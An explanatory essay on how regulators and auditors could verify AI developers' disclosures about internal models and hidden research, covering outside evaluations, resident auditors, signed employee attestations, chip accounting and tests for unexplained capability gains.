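Outsiders can check a developer's description of a model more easily than they can confirm that the developer has no other models. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider had access to them. They think the incentive to mislead is weak, because published frameworks leave a written record that regulators can use later. This seems optimistic when an advance is worth billions of dollars, especially if the developer expects its lead to matter more than a later fine.

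Letting outside evaluators test internal models helps oversight. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR assessed the risks of internal deployment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in 2026. All four let it use their strongest in-house models. METR could test the models it received, but it relied partly on the companies' word that these were their best.

Scher describes 28 ways for governments to check whether anyone is doing forbidden AI research. The methods are meant for an international halt on such research, but some would also help to check ordinary disclosures. Governments could place permanent auditors at AI developers, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at nuclear power plants since 1978. Companies could submit statements signed by at least five employees from different divisions, so that a false report would require several people to cooperate.

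Auditors can count chips, and if a developer had to account for what all its chips were doing, a hidden training run would leave a gap. But an audit that explained 95% of Anthropic's recent spending of nearly $10 billion a quarter would still leave about $500 million unexplained.

Hidden methods are harder for auditors to find than hidden models. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took no more computing capacity than eight high-end chips. Auditors of a large data centre would not notice an experiment of that size. Proving that a method works in a frontier model takes far more computing, so auditors have a better chance of detecting it at that stage.

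Scher also suggests testing models for gains in ability that their developers cannot explain. If a model performs much better than its declared computing and methods should allow, inspectors would have reason to ask what the developer has not declared. Mertens and colleagues found that even the released models of major developers vary widely in efficiency, so inspectors would need a large discrepancy to be confident.
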